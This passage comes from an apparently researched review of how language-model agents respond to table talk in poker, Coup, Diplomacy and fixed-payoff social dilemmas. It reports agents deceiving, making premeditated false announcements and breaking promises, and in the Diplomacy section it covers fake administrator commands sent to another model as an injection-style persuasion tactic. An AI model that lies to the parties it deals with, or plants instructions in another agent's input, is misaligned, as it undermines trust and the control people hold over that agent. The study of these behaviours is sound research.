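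Another explanation is that discussion made players more cautious. Games with discussion lasted one or two rounds longer, which Imran takes in one place to suggest that discussion reduced aggression and in another to suggest that players were more conservative without it. Only the first interpretation makes sense, since players who attack and challenge less tend to stay in the game longer.

Imran also suggests both that discussion impaired the models' judgement of risk and that it helped them work out who held which cards. The second explanation fits the results better. With discussion, players caught more bluffs, and failed challenges made up a smaller share of eliminations. The transcripts also show models openly revealing their cards. After losing a challenge, for example, Gemini 2.5 Pro told the table that both of its cards were Assassins, which would make its next false claim easy to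 catch.

If leaks are the explanation, words changed actions in Coup, but to the speaker's disadvantage. Leaks could also explain why attacks converged slightly on Gemini 2.5 Pro when discussion was on. Imran suggests that the models were influencing one another's choice of target, which is plausible in a six-player game, where several players may want the same rival gone. But a player who announces its plans might attract attacks without anyone else arguing for them.

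### Do models make good use of actions?

Zie1ony thought that poker agents focused more on actions than on words. Even if they do, Llama-3.1-70B didn't use its opponents' actions well. Ilanyan and Jain found that its beliefs were closer to the answer that ignored the opponent's bets than to the answer that used them. The difference was only 0.014 on a scale where 0 means that two sets of probabilities are identical, but its 95% confidence interval was 0.011 to 0.017, so it is unlikely to be chance.

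The model also made much larger errors, such as giving "trash" hands a 17% probability when the calculated figure was 66%. An agent that so badly underestimates how often its opponent has a weak hand may fold too much even if nobody speaks. When the model saw new evidence, its beliefs changed three to six times as much as they should have, and the changes had a correlation of only about 0.06 with the correct ones. It reacted about as strongly to weak evidence as to strong evidence. The study didn't include any remarks, but if the model treated them the same way, an empty threat might affect it as much as a revealing bet.

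The stronger models in PokerBattle made more sensible use of what their opponents did, at least when the harness summarised it for them. Grok saw Claude call twice and then fold to a later bet, and concluded that Claude tended to give way to aggression late in a hand. Another model used the tournament statistics to describe Llama as loose and passive, meaning that it played many hands but seldom raised. These notes show that the models paid attention to actions, but because the players couldn't speak, they don't show whether the models would give actions more weight than words.

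In Coup, models often considered the same actions and reached different conclusions. Late in one game, a player with a single card claimed to be a Duke. Claude Opus noted that two other players had already proved they held Dukes, decided the claim was probably false, and challenged it. But players who prove a claim shuffle that card back into the deck and draw another, so the earlier Dukes could have moved. GPT-5 took account of this and didn't challenge. The claim was true, so Opus's challenge failed.

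### From belief to move

GPT-5 mini made a different mistake about the same claim. It estimated a 27% chance that the player had a Duke, but a 73% chance that it would lose a challenge. A challenge loses only if the player has the card, so by its own estimate the chance of losing was 27%. It decided not to challenge, which may have been right with one card left, but the reason it gave relied on an arithmetic mistake.

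Sobotka and colleagues looked for such breaks inside three open-weight models: Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. In their simplified poker, three players each receive one card from a numbered deck of 20 and bet for up to three rounds. The highest card among players who haven't folded wins. The team also used a hidden-identity word game and repeated two-player games in which each player chooses between actions A and B.

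One test measured how well the models learned from their opponents' moves. Suppose an opponent belongs to one of two types, *z* or *z′*, which choose action *a* with probabilities π*z*(*a*) and π*z′*(*a*). When the opponent plays *a*, Bayes' rule says that the logarithm of the odds on type *z* should change by

log [π*z*(*a*) / π*z′*(*a*)],

which is the logarithm of the likelihood ratio. Sobotka and colleagues tracked how closely the models' actual changes of belief correlated with these ideal changes, using their linear probes to decode the beliefs. The correlation fell to less than half its initial value by round 10 of the A-or-B games, and by turn 3 in poker. The models also changed their beliefs by less as play went on. An agent like this could respond sensibly to an opponent's first bet and make poor use of later ones.

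Another test is relevant to folding, although it doesn't involve messages. Sobotka and colleagues shifted a model's internal vectors in the direction that the probe associated with an opponent holding a higher card. They checked whether the model's moves became more like those it made when an opponent really had a higher card and bet accordingly. For gpt-oss in poker, this happened in only about half of the trials, the rate expected by chance. The equivalent change worked about 70% of the time in the A-or-B games. Either the belief had little influence on the betting, or the model also represents it in some way the probe didn't capture.

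When Sobotka and colleagues wrote the decoded beliefs into the prompt, those beliefs affected the models' actions more than the same beliefs held internally, although payoffs didn't consistently improve. So text can change what a model does even when changing its internal state has little effect. But the experimenters supplied this text, and an agent has more reason to doubt what an opponent tells it.

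The finding that models would have gained in about 95% of games by acting on their decoded beliefs comes from the A-or-B games, not from poker. In those games, Llama's own play achieved only 34.4% of the possible improvement over choosing at random.

Wang found a similar gap in full Texas Hold'em. Claude Haiku 4.5 had to write down its estimated chance of winning, the chance it needed to justify a call, the rule it was using and its decision. Over 150 hands, its move matched a simple reference rule 62.1% of the time. Of the 653 errors that Wang could interpret, 38% involved a badly wrong estimate of its chances, 29% were close decisions, and in the rest it broke its own rule. DeepSeek-Reasoner broke its stated rule in only 8% of its errors, and about half of its errors came from wrong estimates.

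An opponent who can talk might therefore need different arguments for different models. Haiku tended to abandon its rule because a hand seemed "marginal", so a remark that reinforced that impression might make it fold without changing its estimate of its chances. To make DeepSeek fold, the opponent would more often need to convince it that its chances were worse. Wang's agents couldn't talk to each other, so neither idea has been tested.

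Wang showed that a change in instructions can alter Haiku's play. When instructed to apply the rule mechanically, without adding doubts about the quality of its hand, Haiku broke the rule in 6.8% of decisions, down from 13.9%. It is unknown whether an opponent's words can also change how an agent plays.

### A fair test of table talk

Models may fold for bad reasons that have nothing to do with persuasion. *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?* reports that models can explain a plausible strategy and then fail to carry it out consistently, and *PokerSkill* (2026) concludes that even the most advanced model can't play poker well without additional guidance. An experimenter therefore needs to know how often an agent would fold if nobody spoke.

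The simplest experiment replays one decision in three versions, with the same cards, bets and instructions. Suppose Alice faces a 50-chip bet with a hand she folds about 40% of the time. In the first version Bob says nothing. In the second he says something irrelevant, such as "It's raining here." In the third he says, "I have three nines. You should fold." Any extra text may change a model's output, so the effect of Bob's argument is the difference in how often Alice folds between the second and third versions.

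Suppose the persuasive remark raises the fold rate from 40% to 45%. The standard formula for the number of decisions needed in each version is

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²,

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two fold rates. The 1.96 limits the risk of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the experiment 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it exists. With *p*₁ = 0.40 and *p*₂ = 0.45, *n* is about 1,530, or 4,590 decisions for all three versions. At that size, the experimenter would expect about 612 folds after the irrelevant remark and 689 after the persuasive one. A rise to 50% would need only about 385 decisions per version, and a rise to 60% about 95. Someone who watches a few dozen hands could easily miss a useful but modest effect.

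Running this test with DeepSeek V3.2 would cost about $62, even if each decision cost 1.35 cents. Vals AI measured that cost for a whole hand, which can include several decisions. Stronger models can cost many times more.

Replaying the same hand 1,530 times would show only what happens in that hand. It would be better to use a few hundred different hands and run each one several times with each of the three messages. Repeated runs of one hand tend to come out alike, so the analysis has to allow for this, and the experiment may need more runs in total. Most of the decisions should be close, but in a few hands calling should be clearly right, since folding one of those after a false threat would be a sign that the agent is open to manipulation.

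Prepared messages test how easily an agent is persuaded, but not how well agents persuade. Measuring persuasive skill would require having other models write the messages, then replaying the best ones against the same hands. This would help show whether zie1ony's agents faced stubborn opponents or argued badly.

The experimenter should also test agents with and without their own earlier reasoning in the prompt, and with and without a warning that opponents are manipulative. In SweetSoftPillow's thread, zie1ony reported that agents shown their earlier reasoning tend to stick with their first strategy, while agents without it rethink each time and make more mistakes. A remark might therefore have more effect on an agent that starts afresh.

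None of this shows whether agents prefer actions to words, because a bet and a remark usually provide different amounts of evidence. To equalize the evidence, the experimenter could keep Bob's bet and remark the same and change only Alice's notes about his past play. In one version, the notes show that he made this bet twice as often when he was ahead as when he was behind, while his remarks were unrelated to his cards. In the other, he made this remark twice as often when he was ahead, while his bets were unrelated to his cards. The evidence is equally strong in both versions, so an agent that weighs it properly should fold equally often. If it folds more often when the bets are informative, it is giving more weight to actions than to words.

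## Diplomacy: persuasion measured by changed orders

Researchers who study the board game Diplomacy measure persuasion by asking players for their planned moves before any talking starts, then comparing these with the moves the players finally make. Without the first set of moves, nobody could see what a player was planning to do before an opponent spoke.

*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which seven players each control a European power on the eve of the First World War. The map has 75 provinces, 34 of which contain supply centres. Each power starts with three or four centres, and the number it holds determines how many armies and fleets it can keep. A player who captures 18 centres wins. Each turn, the players negotiate in private, where they can promise anything, and then submit written orders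 that take effect simultaneously.

A unit can hold its position, move to a neighbouring province or support another unit. All units are equally strong, so an attacker needs support to drive out a defender, and early in the game much of that support has to come from other players. Promises in Diplomacy are cheap talk, as they are in poker, but two players can both gain by coordinating against a third. In theory, then, what players say can matter more than it does in a poker hand between Alice and Bob.

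### Counting a changed order

Wongkamjan, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *More Victories, Less Cooperation*, turned this sequence of talk and orders into a measure of action-level persuasion. Let *I* be the set of orders a player intends to give before the talk, *a* an order that someone else's message suggests, and *F* the set of orders the player finally submits. Then

Per(*I*, *a*, *F*) = 1 if *a* ∈ *F* and *a* ∉ *I*, and 0 otherwise.

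In words, persuasion occurred if the suggested order is in the final set and was not in the intended set.

In their example, Germany has a fleet in the Skagerrak, the strait between Denmark and Norway, and plans to move it to the North Sea. England suggests that Germany move to Sweden instead and offers to support the move. So *I* contains "Skagerrak to North Sea", and *a* is "Skagerrak to Sweden". If Germany's final orders include the move to Sweden, the formula gives 1. Wongkamjan and colleagues also count broken commitments, which are orders that a player agreed to give and then didn't. Suppose Germany tells England that it will go to Sweden. The possible results include these:

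| Germany's plan before the talk | Germany's final order | Persuaded? | Commitment broken? |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Sea | Sweden | Yes | No |
| North Sea | North Sea | No | Yes |
| North Sea | Norway (attacking England) | No | Yes |
| Sweden | Sweden | No | No |

The formula excludes some cases where a message may have had an effect. In the third row, England's message may well have changed Germany's order by showing that England expected no attack, but Germany didn't do what England suggested. In the fourth row, the message may have stopped Germany from changing its mind. Requests not to do something, such as "stay out of Norway", also fit the formula badly, because a player can comply without adding any particular order to the final set.

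The formula also overstates persuasion, because it counts changes of plan whatever their cause. Germany might switch to Sweden because Russia threatened it, or because it reconsidered on its own. Suppose Germany switches to Sweden in 20 of 100 turns after England's message, and would have switched in 12 without it. The formula gives a success rate of 20%, but the message raised the rate of switching by only 8 percentage points.

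To apply the formula, Wongkamjan and colleagues needed all three inputs for every turn. Human players entered their planned orders before each negotiation. The researchers took the planned orders of Cicero, Meta's Diplomacy program, from its internal records. To find suggested orders in ordinary English, they trained a parser on 8,878 annotated remarks, about half of which contained no move (for example, "Lemme think about your idea").

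They then checked the resulting detector on about 4,800 messages. Its precision for persuasion was 0.81 and its recall was 0.72, so 81 of every 100 cases it flagged were real, and those 81 made up 72% of all real cases. That implies about 113 real cases for every 100 flagged, so the reported rates are probably a little low. The detector also looks back only one message, so it misses plans that two players work out over a long conversation.

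### Cicero among people

Wongkamjan and colleagues ran 24 games, each with two to four people and copies of Cicero in the other seats, for a total of 69 human players and 99 Ciceros. They told the human players to expect a program among their opponents and asked them to guess which opponents were human. Cicero was built specifically to play Diplomacy, unlike a general model prompted to play it. A planning component chooses its moves, and a language model writes messages to fit them.

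Cicero won 20 of the 24 games, but it was much less impressive at talking people into things. It and the human players attempted persuasion equally often, in about 8% of their messages. The attempts succeeded at these rates:

| Sender | Cicero as recipient | Human as recipient |
|---|---|---|
| **Cicero** | 7.0% | 10.9% |
| **Human** | 8.6% | 21.1% |

People succeeded about twice as often as Cicero at persuading human players. When the recipient was Cicero, it made little difference whether the sender was a person or Cicero. Even messages from one person to another changed an order less than 2% of the time, because most messages contained no attempt at persuasion.

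People may have resisted Cicero because they distrusted it rather than because it argued badly. By the end of a game they could usually tell which opponents were programs. They marked 14.4% of the messages they received from Cicero as lies, compared with 7.1% of those from other people. Yet Cicero, though less persuasive, kept its word more often than people did. The detector flagged broken commitments in 0.76% of Cicero's messages to people and in 1.5% of the messages people sent each other, though these figures are rough because only about half of the flagged cases were genuine.

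People marked 5.3% of their messages to Cicero as deliberate lies (273 of 5,151), compared with 2.0% of their messages to other people (45 of 2,276). The people who received those 45 lies caught only five. *Should I Trust You?* (2025) instead uses a proposal's likely effect on the board to flag those that are likely to be deceptive. It estimates that effect with a reward model from Cicero, which scores how well moves turn out.

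Cicero may seem resistant to persuasion because it plans well. A strong planner has often already found the good moves, and the formula gives 0 when the recipient already intended to make the suggested move. The remaining suggestions will include many bad ones, so such a player would look stubborn even if it weighed every suggestion fairly. Similarly, an Alice with a strong hand should be hard to talk into folding.

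### What the talk was worth

Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran 180 games in which Cicero played only against copies of itself. In each game, three of the seven copies could send messages and the other four sent none. The three wrote ordinary English in 60 games. In another 60, only their messages about moves got through, and in the last 60 they sent random messages taken from old games.

Messages restricted to moves helped their senders most, but gained them only 0.2 more supply centres than random messages did (95% interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing France instead of Russia, a middling country, gained a player 2.8 centres (interval 2.0 to 3.6). The effect of a good starting position was about 14 times that of the best kind of message, though the interval for messages allows a gain of up to 0.9 centres.

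This result is consistent with the finding that Cicero persuaded other copies of itself 7% of the time. An order can change without anyone gaining territory, so a player's final number of centres is a poor substitute for comparing orders.

Li and colleagues used a language model to label the messages in about 4,000 online games between humans. Players who discussed specific moves more in a given year tended to gain more centres that year. The correlation was 0.24, the highest for any of the eight tactics they labelled, but it accounts for only about 6% of the variation in gains. The discussion may not have caused the gains, because a player with more units has more moves to discuss and more to offer an ally. Li and colleagues also had small language models write replies in positions from these games. They compared the style of these replies with that of human ones, but did not continue the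 games to see whether anyone's orders changed.

### General models, and labels in place of orders

Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2026), in *Democratizing Diplomacy*, built a harness that lets language models play the full game without special training. It describes the board in text and gives each model a list of legal moves. It can also replay a single turn many times from a saved position, and the team used this to compare ways of persuading.

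They set up a 1920 position in which every other power considered Turkey an enemy, and told the model playing Turkey to improve those relationships in a single phase of negotiation. It had to use one of six styles: reasoning, a sincere apology, lying, an appeal to empathy, an appeal to fairness, or a message posing as a command from an administrator. DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1 mini each played Turkey, with 20 trials of each style. Mistral-Small, a model with 24 billion parameters, controlled all the recipients.

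Lies succeeded 11% of the time and the fake administrator commands 31%. Apologies also succeeded noticeably more often than the appeals to reason, empathy and fairness, which had so few successes that their true rates could be close to zero.

The fake commands' advantage is less clear than those two percentages suggest. A caption in the same paper describes their success rate as similar to the best other style's, although they shifted relationships more than twice as far. The percentages and the caption could both be right if the percentages are averages over the three persuaders, since GPT-4.1 mini had almost no success without the fake command. Twenty trials also give only a rough estimate. If a persuader succeeds in 6 of them, the 95% interval for its true success rate is about 15% to 52%.

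More importantly, the experiment measured changes in relationship labels rather than in orders. The harness prompts each model to rate every other power as an enemy, unfriendly, neutral, friendly or an ally. Duffy and colleagues counted a success whenever a recipient moved Turkey up from "enemy", even if only to "unfriendly". This is a change in stance, which is what most persuasion experiments outside games report. The label goes into the model's later prompts and could well affect its orders, but a power that rates Turkey as unfriendly can still attack it.

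The fake commands also work differently from the other five styles. A model receives both its real instructions and its opponents' messages as text, and a message written to look like an instruction exploits this. Such a message is manipulation even if it makes no false claim about the game, because it gives the recipient no reason to think better of Turkey. Mistral-Small had no instructions about whether to obey or resist these messages, and a warning in the prompt might have protected it. Results from one small model from 2025 are also weak evidence about larger or newer ones.

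The same harness could measure changed orders if researchers also asked each model for its orders before it negotiates, which would supply the set *I* in Wongkamjan's formula. According to the prompts in the appendix to a 2025 version of the paper, Duffy and colleagues already ask each model, after it negotiates, which moves it intends to make and whether it will honour its agreements. A researcher could then replay the turn without the message to learn how often the model would have changed its order anyway. Replaying one turn uses about an eightieth as much text as playing whole games, and Duffy and colleagues ran 120 replays for less than $10.

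### Promises that never become orders

Duffy and colleagues did compare words with orders when they studied promises. They followed four models, each playing France in eight games. One copy of GPT-4o picked out France's promises from its messages, and another judged from the next set of orders whether France had kept them. On average, Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51%, with Qwen3 and Mistral-Small in between. The rates depended heavily on what the model had promised:

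| Share of promises broken | Defence (such as a non-aggression pact) | Neutrality | Joint attack | Support for a unit or position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 10% | 60% | 66% |
| Qwen3 | 34% | 25% | 62% | 74% |
| Mistral-Small | 29% | 23% | 78% | 76% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49% | 30% | 62% | 72% |

Kimi-K2 broke a larger share of its promises than Gemini did, mostly because it broke promises of defence and neutrality two to three times as often. Kimi-K2 also promised joint attacks far more often, and every model often broke those promises, but this explains little of the gap. If Kimi-K2 had made the same mix of promises as Gemini and broken each type at its own usual rate, it would still have broken about 48% of them.

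Duffy and colleagues suggest that the models understand which promises would most restrict their freedom, and break those. Incompetence could produce much the same pattern. A model can keep a promise of neutrality by doing nothing, but a promise of support requires a precisely worded order matching the ally's move. Under the harness's instructions, the model must work out orders supporting other players' units for itself, because its list of possible orders leaves them out. The game engine rejected between 6% and 14% of orders in the main benchmark, and the judge counted a failure to act as a broken promise whatever the reason. The recipient loses the support either way, but only deliberate betrayal would count as deception.

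The judging is another weak point. Duffy and colleagues compared three copies of GPT-4o on 50 messages and found 84% agreement, which shows that the model's judgments were fairly consistent but not that they were correct. Broken promises are easier to count reliably in games with fixed payoffs, because each promise is to take one of a few possible actions.

A promise that is usually broken can still be informative. Kimi-K2 kept 28% of its promises of support. If it would have given that support only 5% of the time without promising it, the promise makes support more than five times as likely. An ally that can prepare to use the support without giving up much should do so, but one whose attack will fail without the support should not count on it.

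### Whether negotiation helps the better planner

Kimi-K2 and OpenAI's o3 had the two highest scores in Duffy and colleagues' benchmark, where each played France against six copies of a small model, Devstral-Small. The score combines how long a player survives, how many centres it holds and how early it wins. o3 led Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points without negotiation (p = 0.021) but by only 0.65 points with it, a lead that could easily be chance (p = 0.79).

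The other players rated o3 unusually well even when it had a large army. Duffy and colleagues propose that these good relationships hurt its results by making it reluctant to take territory from its allies. If so, talk changed o3's actions to its disadvantage. But Kimi-K2 may have gained from being able to threaten other players, or the lead may not have changed at all. The two p-values imply a standard error of about 2.8 for the drop of about 2.5 points, so the results don't establish that negotiation narrowed the lead.

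*SPIN-Bench* (2025) reports a similar effect in older models. OpenAI's o1 ended with far fewer supply centres when negotiation was on, while DeepSeek-R1 showed no significant decline. *SPIN-Bench* suggests that conversation disrupts planning. If so, messages could change a model's actions without persuading it of anything. Alternatively, o1's rivals may have used the conversation to coordinate against it.

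### Threats with something behind them

The clearest cases of a model giving way involve threats that the sender could carry out. In one of Duffy and colleagues' games, Kimi-K2 played Turkey and o3 played Russia. Russia demanded Constantinople in exchange for a ceasefire. Turkey agreed, although it could have defended itself, and Russia took the city and then moved on Ankara. Two years after the demand, Turkey accepted a suggestion that it disband its last unit, and volunteered intelligence about Italy. In another game, Kimi-K2 made the threats. Playing France, it ordered Italy, played by Devstral-Small, to pull back its armies. Italy complied, and France later invaded it anyway.

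These are chosen examples, and nobody recorded what Turkey or Italy had planned before the threats arrived. It is also hard to attribute a change in orders to the words, because Turkey could see Russia's armies on the border as well as read Russia's demands, just as Alice sees Bob's bet along with his remark.

*Age of LLM*, the two-player war game in which losing models often boasted, offers a cleaner example because the threatened player could not check part of the threat. Each side can win by building up 25 units of uranium and launching a bomb, and neither can see the other's stock. DeepSeek V4 Pro had 24 units but told GLM 5.2 that it had 25 and an operational silo, and that GLM must accept a draw or lose. GLM, which had only 11, called the threat credible and accepted the draw. A working mine adds a unit each turn, so DeepSeek's message was close to an honest warning.

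That was the only one of 14 peace offers to succeed. Models also accepted 3 of 59 demands for surrender and 3 of 46 proposed ceasefires, so 7 of 119 formal proposals succeeded, or about 6%. Refusing can be the better choice, so the low rate isn't evidence that the models ignored what they read. A draw is worth one point and a win three, so a player that rates its chance of winning above a third should refuse peace. A ceasefire is risky because it stops conventional attacks but still allows either side to launch a bomb. The player that accepted peace was far behind in the uranium race and had good reason to take the draw.

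### A simpler game of conquest

Diplomacy requires so much planning that its results can obscure how skilled a player is at talking. O'Neill and colleagues designed *Cooperate to Compete* to reduce that problem. Four players fight over 12 territories, and each secretly aims to conquer two particular regions. Players can see only the territories they own or border. Once per turn, a player may open a private conversation of up to eight messages with one rival. It may also place up to two troops on rivals' territories, but it cannot use those troops to strengthen its own. The agents ran on six models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, and the study covered more than 1,100 games, 82 of which included a person.

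An agent's win rate fell from 22.2% to 12.3% when it could not negotiate. Its three rivals could still make deals with one another, so the drop measures the disadvantage of being excluded from negotiation, not the effect of removing negotiation for everyone. Cicero's games against itself measure how much real messages gain over random ones, so the two results can both be right.

The agents reached a deal in 94% of negotiations, and in about two thirds they accepted the first proposal without a counteroffer. People reached fewer deals (O'Neill and colleagues give 83.5% in their results and 73.5% in their introduction) and seldom promised troops to a rival. The agents kept 70% of their agreements and people kept 65%, a difference that could be due to chance.

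But an agreement alone doesn't show persuasion, because an agent that promises not to attack a neighbour may never have meant to attack it. O'Neill and colleagues did not compare agents' plans before and after each conversation. Their experiments with instructions come closer to measuring persuasion. When they told an agent to seek more support, the promises of troops it received rose from 0.29 to 0.56 per deal. The other agents had not changed, so the extra promises came from what this agent said or whom it said it to. Its win rate also rose, to 30.9%.

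Two other instructions worked about as well. An agent told to press for better terms also won 30.9% of its games. It made or demanded more counteroffers but still closed 95% of its deals, so harder bargaining rarely drove its partners away. An agent told to deceive when necessary won 32.7%. The share of its negotiations that contained a deceptive message, judging by its private reasoning, rose from 21% to 83%, but the share of agreements it kept fell only from 71% to 62%. Most of the added deception must therefore have involved something other than breaking deals, such as hiding its goals.

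None of these changes in win rate would be statistically significant under a strict correction for multiple comparisons. O'Neill and colleagues tested five modifications to the agents, so the correction would require a p-value below 0.01. All the win-rate results miss that threshold, including the loss from being unable to negotiate (p = 0.013). The evidence that the agents bargained differently is much stronger, with p-values below 0.00001 for both the increase in promises of troops and the drop in first offers accepted.

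## Promises and announcements in games with fixed payoffs

In games with fixed payoffs, software can check whether an agent did what it announced, and a researcher can calculate what the agent gains by breaking its word.

### Plan, announcement, action

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Lie*, had groups of five agents play the same game for ten rounds. Each round had three stages:

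1. Each agent privately wrote down the action it planned to take, what it would announce, and how it would respond to the others.
2. The agents announced their intended actions in turn, each seeing the announcements made before its own.
3. After reading all the announcements, each agent privately chose its actual action.

After each round, the agents saw what everyone had announced, done and earned. Each then gave every other agent a trust score from 1 to 5 and a short comment, which went into its prompt for planning the next round. The agents ran on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 or Llama 4 Maverick. They played six games, with 20 repetitions of each set-up.

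An agent breaks a commitment if its final action differs from its announcement, and the commitment-breaking rate is the share of announcements that agents break. A broken commitment is premeditated if the agent's private plan also differed from its announcement. So

premeditation rate = (broken commitments where plan ≠ announcement) / (all broken commitments).

### One round of the Diner's Dilemma

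Five diners agree to split the bill equally. The cheap dish costs $2 and gives $5 worth of enjoyment, and the expensive dish costs $8 and gives $10 worth. A diner's payoff is her enjoyment minus a fifth of the total bill.

| Orders | Each diner pays | Payoff from cheap dish | Payoff from expensive dish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cheap | 2.00 | 3.00 | – |
| 4 cheap, 1 expensive | 3.20 | 1.80 | 6.80 |
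| 1 cheap, 4 expensive | 6.80 | −1.80 | 3.20 |
| 5 expensive | 8.00 | – | 2.00 |

Suppose all five announce that they will order the cheap dish. If they all do, each ends up with 3. If Alice orders the expensive dish instead, she gets 6.80 and the other four get 1.80. Switching gives her 5 more in enjoyment and adds 1.20 to her share of the bill, so she gains 3.80 whatever the others order. If all five order the expensive dish, each ends up with 2. This is a five-player prisoner's dilemma, and Alice's announcement is not self-committing.

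Alice's broken commitment is premeditated if she privately planned to announce cheap and order expensive, but not if she planned to order cheap, announced it, and changed her mind after reading the other announcements.

### How often agents kept their word

In groups where all five agents ran on the same model, they broke these percentages of their commitments:

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
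|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 96.7 | 26.7 | 98.4 |
| El Farol Bar (going out pays only if fewer than half go) | 49.3 | 36.6 | 98.6 |
| Tragedy of the Commons (a lake collapses if the total catch is too big) | 74.2 | 53.8 | 10.1 |
| Volunteer's Dilemma (everyone loses unless somebody volunteers) | 29.2 | 61.9 | 65.7 |
| Public Goods (contributions to a pool grow and everyone shares them) | 25.5 | 19.8 | 87.6 |
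| Weakest Link (the lowest effort sets everyone's reward) | 15.3 | 0.0 | 25.0 |

Each model's honesty depended heavily on the game. The paper's abstract also says that the same model ranged from perfect honesty to near-total deviation, but those extremes come from two different models, Claude (0% deviation) and Llama (98.6%).

GPT and Claude were most honest in Weakest Link, the game in which the players' interests are most closely aligned. Each agent chooses an effort from 0 to 5 and earns three times the group's lowest effort minus twice its own. Everyone does best if everyone chooses 5, so an agent that plans to choose 5 has no reason to hide it. Claude agents announced 5 and chose 5 every time. GPT agents kept about 85% of their commitments but earned an average of 0.62 out of a possible 5, so the promises they kept can't have earned them much.

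In the Diner's Dilemma, Llama agents broke nearly all their commitments, yet earned an average of 2.99, almost the full cooperative payoff. They announced that they would order the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. Payoffs depend only on the orders, and hearing four others announce "expensive" hardly ever led a Llama agent to order the expensive dish. The agents gave one another an average trust score of 1.07, close to the lowest possible, even though they cooperated almost perfectly. GPT agents broke their commitments by announcing the cheap dish and ordering the expensive one, and they earned exactly 2.

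Agents could also become more honest without cooperating more. In the first round of the Diner's Dilemma, every Claude agent broke its commitment. From the second round on, between 6% and 28% did. But their average payoff stayed at 2, because they kept ordering the expensive dish and had only started announcing that they would.

In Public Goods, GPT and Claude each broke at least 97% of their commitments in the first round and fewer than 10% in the last. Each agent starts with 5 tokens, and the group's contributions grow by half before everyone shares them, so an average contribution of *c* tokens gives an average payoff of 5 + *c*/2. The last-round payoffs were 6.07 for Claude and 5.03 for GPT, which implies that Claude's agents were contributing about two tokens each, up from none, while GPT's were contributing almost nothing.

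The published figures imply that about 79% of broken commitments were premeditated across all 18 combinations of model and game, although GPT's rate in the Volunteer's Dilemma was only 4.5%. The prompts may have encouraged premeditation. The first-stage prompt has separate questions about what the agent will do and what it will say, which could suggest that the two ought to differ, and the final-stage prompt includes the agent's own plan again. Shi and colleagues also caution that a written plan may not reflect what the model is computing.

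### When announcements changed plans

The private plans also make it possible to ask whether the other agents' announcements changed what an agent did, much as Wongkamjan and colleagues compared Diplomacy orders before and after negotiation. Shi and colleagues don't report this directly, but in the three games with only two actions, their figures show how often an agent's final action differed from its plan:

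| Share of final actions that differed from the plan | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diner's Dilemma | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.6% |
| El Farol Bar | 38.5% | 31.6% | 0.0% |
| Volunteer's Dilemma | 46.3% | 35.6% | 9.5% |

The results for GPT and Claude are close to what cheap-talk theory predicts. Announcements shouldn't matter in the Diner's Dilemma, but they can in the other two games, where an agent's best action depends on what the others do. As in Diplomacy, the figures are upper limits on persuasion, because no set-up omitted the announcements for comparison.

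Listening to each other's announcements didn't make the agents good at coordinating. In the Volunteer's Dilemma, a volunteer gets 0 and everyone else gets 1. If nobody volunteers, everyone loses 5. In the first round, 60% of Claude agents announced that they would volunteer, but none did in any of the 20 repetitions. An agent that believed even one of those announcements had no reason to volunteer.

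### One outsider at the table

Shi and colleagues also mixed the models, usually by placing one agent among four that ran on a different model. They argue that Llama treats announcements in the Diner's Dilemma as binding, while GPT and Claude do not. When GPT or Claude agents announce that they will order the cheap dish, Llama orders it, but they order the expensive one.

The payoff gaps are easy to interpret because everyone pays the same share of the bill. A diner who orders the expensive dish always finishes exactly 5 ahead of one who orders the cheap dish. An average gap of 2.5 therefore means that one side ordered the expensive dish in 50 percentage points more of its rounds than the other. The conference abstract by Shi and colleagues mentions gaps of up to 5.00, which is the most the rules allow. The largest ten-round average in the paper's table for this game is 4.49:

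| Lone agent | Other four agents | Lone agent's lead when announcing first | Lead when announcing last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | GPT | −1.55 | −2.45 |
| Llama | Claude | −2.60 | −2.77 |
| GPT | Llama | 1.55 | 4.49 |
| Claude | Llama | 4.04 | 3.56 |
| Claude | GPT | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| GPT | Claude | 0.00 | 0.01 |

The gaps appeared in the first round and did not close over the next nine. A lone Llama agent did worse when it announced last, after hearing everyone else. GPT and Claude tied because both always ordered the expensive dish.

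Llama clearly loses in these pairings, but misplaced trust in announcements explains only part of the loss. When a lone Llama agent announced first, the GPT agents broke 79% of their commitments and the Claude agents only 14%. The payoffs imply that both models ordered the expensive dish in virtually every round, so GPT must usually have lied about its order and Claude must usually have admitted it. If Llama lost only because it believed false promises, it should have lost more to GPT, but it lost more to Claude, whether it announced first or last.

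When Llama played with Claude agents, it ordered the cheap dish in about half the rounds, although they announced "cheap" only about 14% of the time. It must often have ordered the cheap dish after they said they would order the expensive one. A simpler explanation than trust is that the models have different habits of play. Llama ordered the cheap dish almost every time with other Llama agents, and it kept doing so, though less often, with the Claude agents, which never ordered it. Trust may still explain some of Llama's losses to GPT, which made it many more false promises.

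Neither explanation accounts for one reversal in the results. When two Llama agents played with three GPT agents, the Llama agents finished 2.85 points ahead.

A large gap doesn't always mean that one side has exploited the other. Shi and colleagues describe the gaps in the El Farol Bar game as minimal, but their table includes one of 8.51. In this game, an agent that goes to the bar gains 10 if fewer than half the group goes and loses 5 otherwise, and one that stays home gets nothing. Four Llama agents kept announcing that they would go and then stayed home. An agent that believed them would have stayed home too, but a lone Claude agent, announcing last, went anyway and averaged 8.55. The Llama agents lost nothing when Claude went. By the second half of the game, Claude gave them an average trust score of 1.06, so it seems to have relied on their actions rather than their announcements,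 as zie1ony thought poker agents did.

### Promises the models did not write

A companion study, *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), tested nine models in single rounds of the same six games. The models deviated from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios. In the games with two actions, when the models could gain by deviating, they did so more than 70% of the time.

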